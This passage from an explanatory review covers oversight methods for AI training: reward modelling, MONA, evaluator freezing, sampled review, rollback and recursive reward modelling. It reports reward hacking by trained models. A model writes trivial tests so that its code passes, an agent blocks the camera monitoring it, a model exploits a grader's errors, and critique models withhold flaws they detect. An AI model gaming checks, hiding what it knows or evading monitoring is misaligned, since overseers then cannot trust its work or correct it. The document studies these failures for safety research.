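People can also supply the reward through their judgements. Leike and colleagues (2018) set out this approach, *reward modelling*, in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*. A separate network learns to predict what people will prefer, and its predictions become the reward. If it gives answers $A$ and $B$ the rewards $r_A$ and $r_B$, its predicted probability that a person prefers $A$ is usually

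$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_A-r_B)}}.$$

If output $A$ has a reward of 2 and the other output has a reward of 1, there is a 73 per cent chance that the person prefers $A$. People keep judging new outputs while the system trains, so the network can learn about new tricks as they appear.

Developers now use versions of this method to train most chatbots, so it is the most widely tested approach in this section, and its weaknesses are well known. Laidlaw and colleagues note that people sometimes approve of unhelpful answers that fool them, which rewards deception, and that judging one reply at a time discourages the model from asking questions. The network can also be wrong about outputs unlike those people have judged, and a model in training may learn to exploit these errors, as one did with Gadetsky and colleagues' supervised grader.

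*MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025), from Google DeepMind, changes how far ahead the reward reaches. Ordinary training credits an action with everything that follows from it. MONA, short for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval", credits it only with its immediate reward plus a person's or a model's approval of the step:

$$r_t + A(s_t, a_t) \quad\text{instead of}\quad r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots$$

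The approval $A$ can take the future into account, because it reflects how useful the overseer expects the step to be. But the agent gains nothing from consequences that the overseer didn't foresee.

Suppose a model first writes tests for a program and then writes the program. Its program passes 60 per cent of the time if the tests are thorough and every time if they are trivial. Ordinary training rewards the model for writing trivial tests because they lead to later success, so it writes them more often. Under MONA, the reward for the tests is only the overseer's rating of them, which might be 0.8 for thorough tests and 0.1 for trivial ones, so the model has no reason to write easier tests to help its program pass.

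Farquhar and colleagues tested MONA in three settings. Two used language models on two-step tasks, and the third was a simple grid world where an agent could block the camera monitoring it. Ordinary training led to reward hacking over several steps, which MONA prevented even though the overseer couldn't detect it. MONA doesn't prevent reward hacking that takes only one step.

Under MONA, an agent can't learn a good plan whose early steps look useless to the overseer. Byrnes points out that Silver and Sutton want agents to find effective strategies that people don't understand, while their colleagues who developed MONA treat such strategies as a danger. He considers MONA too limiting for very capable AI. A company that accepted the restriction might face competitors that didn't, and small experiments can't measure how much performance its AI would lose on long, difficult projects.

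### Procedures around the training

Other proposals leave the learning method alone and control when it may change. One is to freeze the evaluator until people approve a new version. Earlier experiments tested frozen evaluators but not human approval. Results from Shafayat and colleagues and from Zhou suggest that freezing the evaluator stops the standard from drifting, but the system can still learn to exploit it. No experiment covered here has measured how often people would need to replace the evaluator or whether they would notice that a new version was worse.

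Periodic human review of samples is easy to arrange, but it can miss rare failures. If one output in 1,000 is harmful, a reviewer who reads 100 random outputs has about a 10 per cent chance of seeing a harmful one. Reading 3,000 raises the chance to 95 per cent. Reviews can also come too late if safety collapses suddenly, as it did in Shao and colleagues' service agent. Some systems call for a person only when they get stuck. *Qualixar OS* (Bhardwaj, 2026) describes software that manages teams of AI agents and asks for human review after a judge has rejected five redesigns. This trigger wouldn't catch bad work that the judge accepts.

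Returning to an earlier version has better support, at least for accuracy. Shafayat and colleagues needed only a small set of known answers to find roughly the best point in a training run, so developers who save copies during training could go back to it. The evidence for safety is thinner because Wang and colleagues proposed rollback in their work on the self-evolution trilemma but didn't test it. Developers also need a measure of drift that detects harmful changes without reacting to every useful one. Bhardwaj's software monitors how far agents' outputs have moved from their earlier distribution. Its reported test used 20 tasks designed for the purpose and measured whether the agents finished their work, not whether the monitor detected drift.

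Huxiu's *递归自我改进(RSI)成为AI界新焦点* (2026), a commentary on recursive self-improvement republished by a Chinese news site, proposes five levels to determine when a developer has to add stronger safeguards. Ordinary AI help with research would need no extra rules. A system that optimises towards a fixed goal would have to run in isolation and keep logs, and one that changes its own structure would need outside testing. A system that does most of the research would need a licence and continuous audits, and unsupervised development of full self-improvement would be forbidden in principle. The commentary also proposes separating evaluation from the other stages, so that no single system controls the whole loop, and requiring human approval for every major change.

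These rules are only proposals, and regulators would first have to agree on how to tell the levels apart. The Institute for Security and Technology, an American non-profit, has started a research programme on this with an $875,000 grant. According to its announcement, there are no agreed signals for when self-improvement should lead to closer monitoring. *Drawing the Line on Recursive Self-Improvement* (Jackson, 2026), the programme's first article on thresholds, examines how to distinguish routine AI development from true self-improvement, and which arrangements need stronger safeguards. Experiments can't completely settle where to set a threshold, because that partly depends on how much risk is acceptable. They could show whether a proposed signal appears early enough to be useful, but nobody seems to have done this yet.

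### Judging work beyond one's own ability

All these methods rely at some point on people, who may be unable to judge the system's work. An off switch is of little use to someone who can't tell when to press it, and a person's approval of a single step means little if they can't understand it.

Leike and colleagues propose training other AI systems to help with the judging, an approach they call *recursive reward modelling*. Someone evaluating a long fantasy novel might use one assistant to summarise the plot, another to check the grammar and another to follow how the characters develop. People train each assistant by judging its work, which should be easier than judging the whole novel. The assistants can then help train a more capable system, which can help with harder judgements. This works only if judging is easier than doing the task at every stage, and if the assistants' mistakes don't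 build up from one stage to the next. They presented it as a direction for research and didn't test it.

Later experiments suggest that assistance helps somewhat. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022), researchers at OpenAI trained language models to criticise summaries. People who saw these criticisms found about 50 per cent more flaws, including some in deliberately misleading summaries written by other people. But the models seemed able to detect flaws that they didn't mention, which is a problem if people rely on the models to point them out.

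*Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) tested AI help with fact-checking. Participants rated the accuracy of AI-written sentences, some with information from an AI assistant and a warning that it might be misleading. The assistant made people more accurate, but they relied on it too much when it showed its verdict, explanation and confidence. When it showed only the evidence it had found, they were better at deciding whether to trust it. Combining human and AI ratings according to the AI's confidence worked better than using either alone.

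These results support giving people evidence to examine instead of a conclusion to accept. However, they come from tasks that researchers could mark, and an experiment on work that no expert can judge would have no answer key. The nearest substitute is to give people problems that are too hard for them but not for a specialist, then mark their answers against the specialist's. This can show whether assistance narrows a known gap in ability, but not whether the same help would still work on problems that are too hard for specialists too.
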